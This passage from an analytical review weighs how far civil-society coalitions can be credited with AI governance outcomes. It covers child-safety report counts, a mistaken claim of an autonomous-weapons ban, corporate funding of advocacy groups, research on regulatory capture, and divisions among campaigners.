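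The clearest AI example of a hard-to-interpret measure is the number of CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI, which passed a million in 2025. Most of those reports came from Amazon's search of its own training data, the kind of search campaigners had asked for, so the rise is not by itself evidence that the child-safety pledge of April 2024 failed. Some of the increase surely reflects more AI-generated abuse material, because image and video generators improved a great deal in those years, but it is impossible to tell how much from the total.

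The same counts can also understate abuse. If a service encrypts its messages, its reports fall because the company can no longer see the images, whether or not people have stopped sending them. A better measure would keep the method of searching the same, for example by giving each new model the same set of abusive requests and recording how many it refuses. Britain's planned legal defence for testers would make such tests possible there.

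### A victory that the record does not support

Campaigners' own accounts tend to give the coalitions too much credit. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* (2026) states that civil society groups "have been successful in advocating for a ban on fully autonomous weapons" at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its source is an interview that CIVICUS itself published in November 2024.

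No such ban exists. When CIVICUS wrote, governments had not even agreed to draft one, and the instrument they have since agreed to draft may not be binding. The sentence could mean that campaigners got a ban discussed, which is true, but on the five-stage scale that counts as "changed procedure" rather than "adopted rule".

CIVICUS may have made the slip honestly, and it is not the main campaigner on these weapons. But a donor who believed the sentence might conclude that the work was finished, just when the coalition most needed support. It is easy to check whether a treaty exists, but much harder to check a claim to have caused something, such as the 5Rights Foundation's statement that governments' new commitments on children were a "direct outcome" of its advocacy.

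### Who pays for the coalitions

How much credit a coalition deserves also depends on its members and supporters. The Internet Watch Foundation takes membership fees from internet companies, Anthropic is the best-known donor behind Public First, and Common Sense Media wrote a ballot measure with OpenAI. These arrangements do not make the groups insincere, but they make it harder to tell how much the groups influenced the results, because a company that helps pay for or draft a demand may have been ready to meet it anyway.

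Foundations have a less visible influence on what campaigners ask for. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries and found that 106 had active policies on AI literacy, but only 39 protected workers and 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds work on AI, partly blames this gap on funders and advocates favouring work that is "measurable, fundable, and less contested". This is an unusual admission from a funder, but the figures cannot prove it, because governments also find it easier to offer training than to let an independent body inspect them.

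Companies have other ways to shape the debate. Birhane and colleagues note that large technology firms sponsor the leading academic conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one where the researchers presented their paper. They also cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which none of the 25 most quoted voices came from civil society. In the *New York Times*, technology companies supplied 67 percent of the quotations and civil society 6 percent.

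Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms by which industry can capture regulation, then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The most common were efforts to shape public debate and contentious readings of existing law. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and they could not have done so from news coverage, which includes only the influence that journalists notice.

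### Who gets heard

Few studies have asked campaigners what happened when they tried to help write AI rules. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a report by master's students in Geneva, identified seventeen possible interviewees from the talks on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and interviewed six. They described a lack of money, discussions too technical to follow and the influence of corporate interests. Ki and colleagues blamed the institutions more than the groups' lack of expertise, because officials had provided few usable ways to take part. Six people are too few to represent a whole sector, and those who took part in the talks may be more positive, or more frustrated, than those who never got that far.

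Murdie and colleagues tracked about a thousand human rights organisations in Reuters reports from 1990 to 2015. On average, nine out of ten did not appear at all in a given year, and groups based in rich countries usually appeared more often than those in poorer ones. Statistical studies of shaming that use such data therefore mostly measure the work of a few famous organisations, and researchers relying on them would probably credit Amnesty even if a local group did the decisive work.

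Even well-organised groups may win less in countries that depend on foreign technology. When countries in the Global South had an active policy on an issue that Adams and colleagues examined, it was binding in 22 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent in the North. Dhar attributes this to a lack of bargaining power, since these governments are trying to regulate systems they cannot replace.

### Divided campaigns

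Coalitions also lose influence by fighting each other. According to Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, after the UN adopted guiding principles on business and human rights, some groups wanted to use them, others held out for a binding treaty, and each side spent much of its energy attacking the other.

AI campaigners run the same risk, and newcomers are bringing further disagreements. Low (2026) drew on nine interviews and eight reports for *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped write a report on the threat AI poses to the climate, while WWF Sweden co-wrote one on how AI could speed up a green transition. People in these organisations told Low that they must not be "divided and conquered", and many were looking for workable compromises with digital-rights groups. Still, more than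 130 organisations signed a joint statement on AI's environmental harms for the Paris summit.

The older split between groups concerned with discrimination and groups concerned with catastrophe makes credit especially hard to assign. For example, the groups concerned with catastrophe got more of what they wanted from the EU's code of practice, but that may be only because the companies had already decided to do what those groups were asking for.
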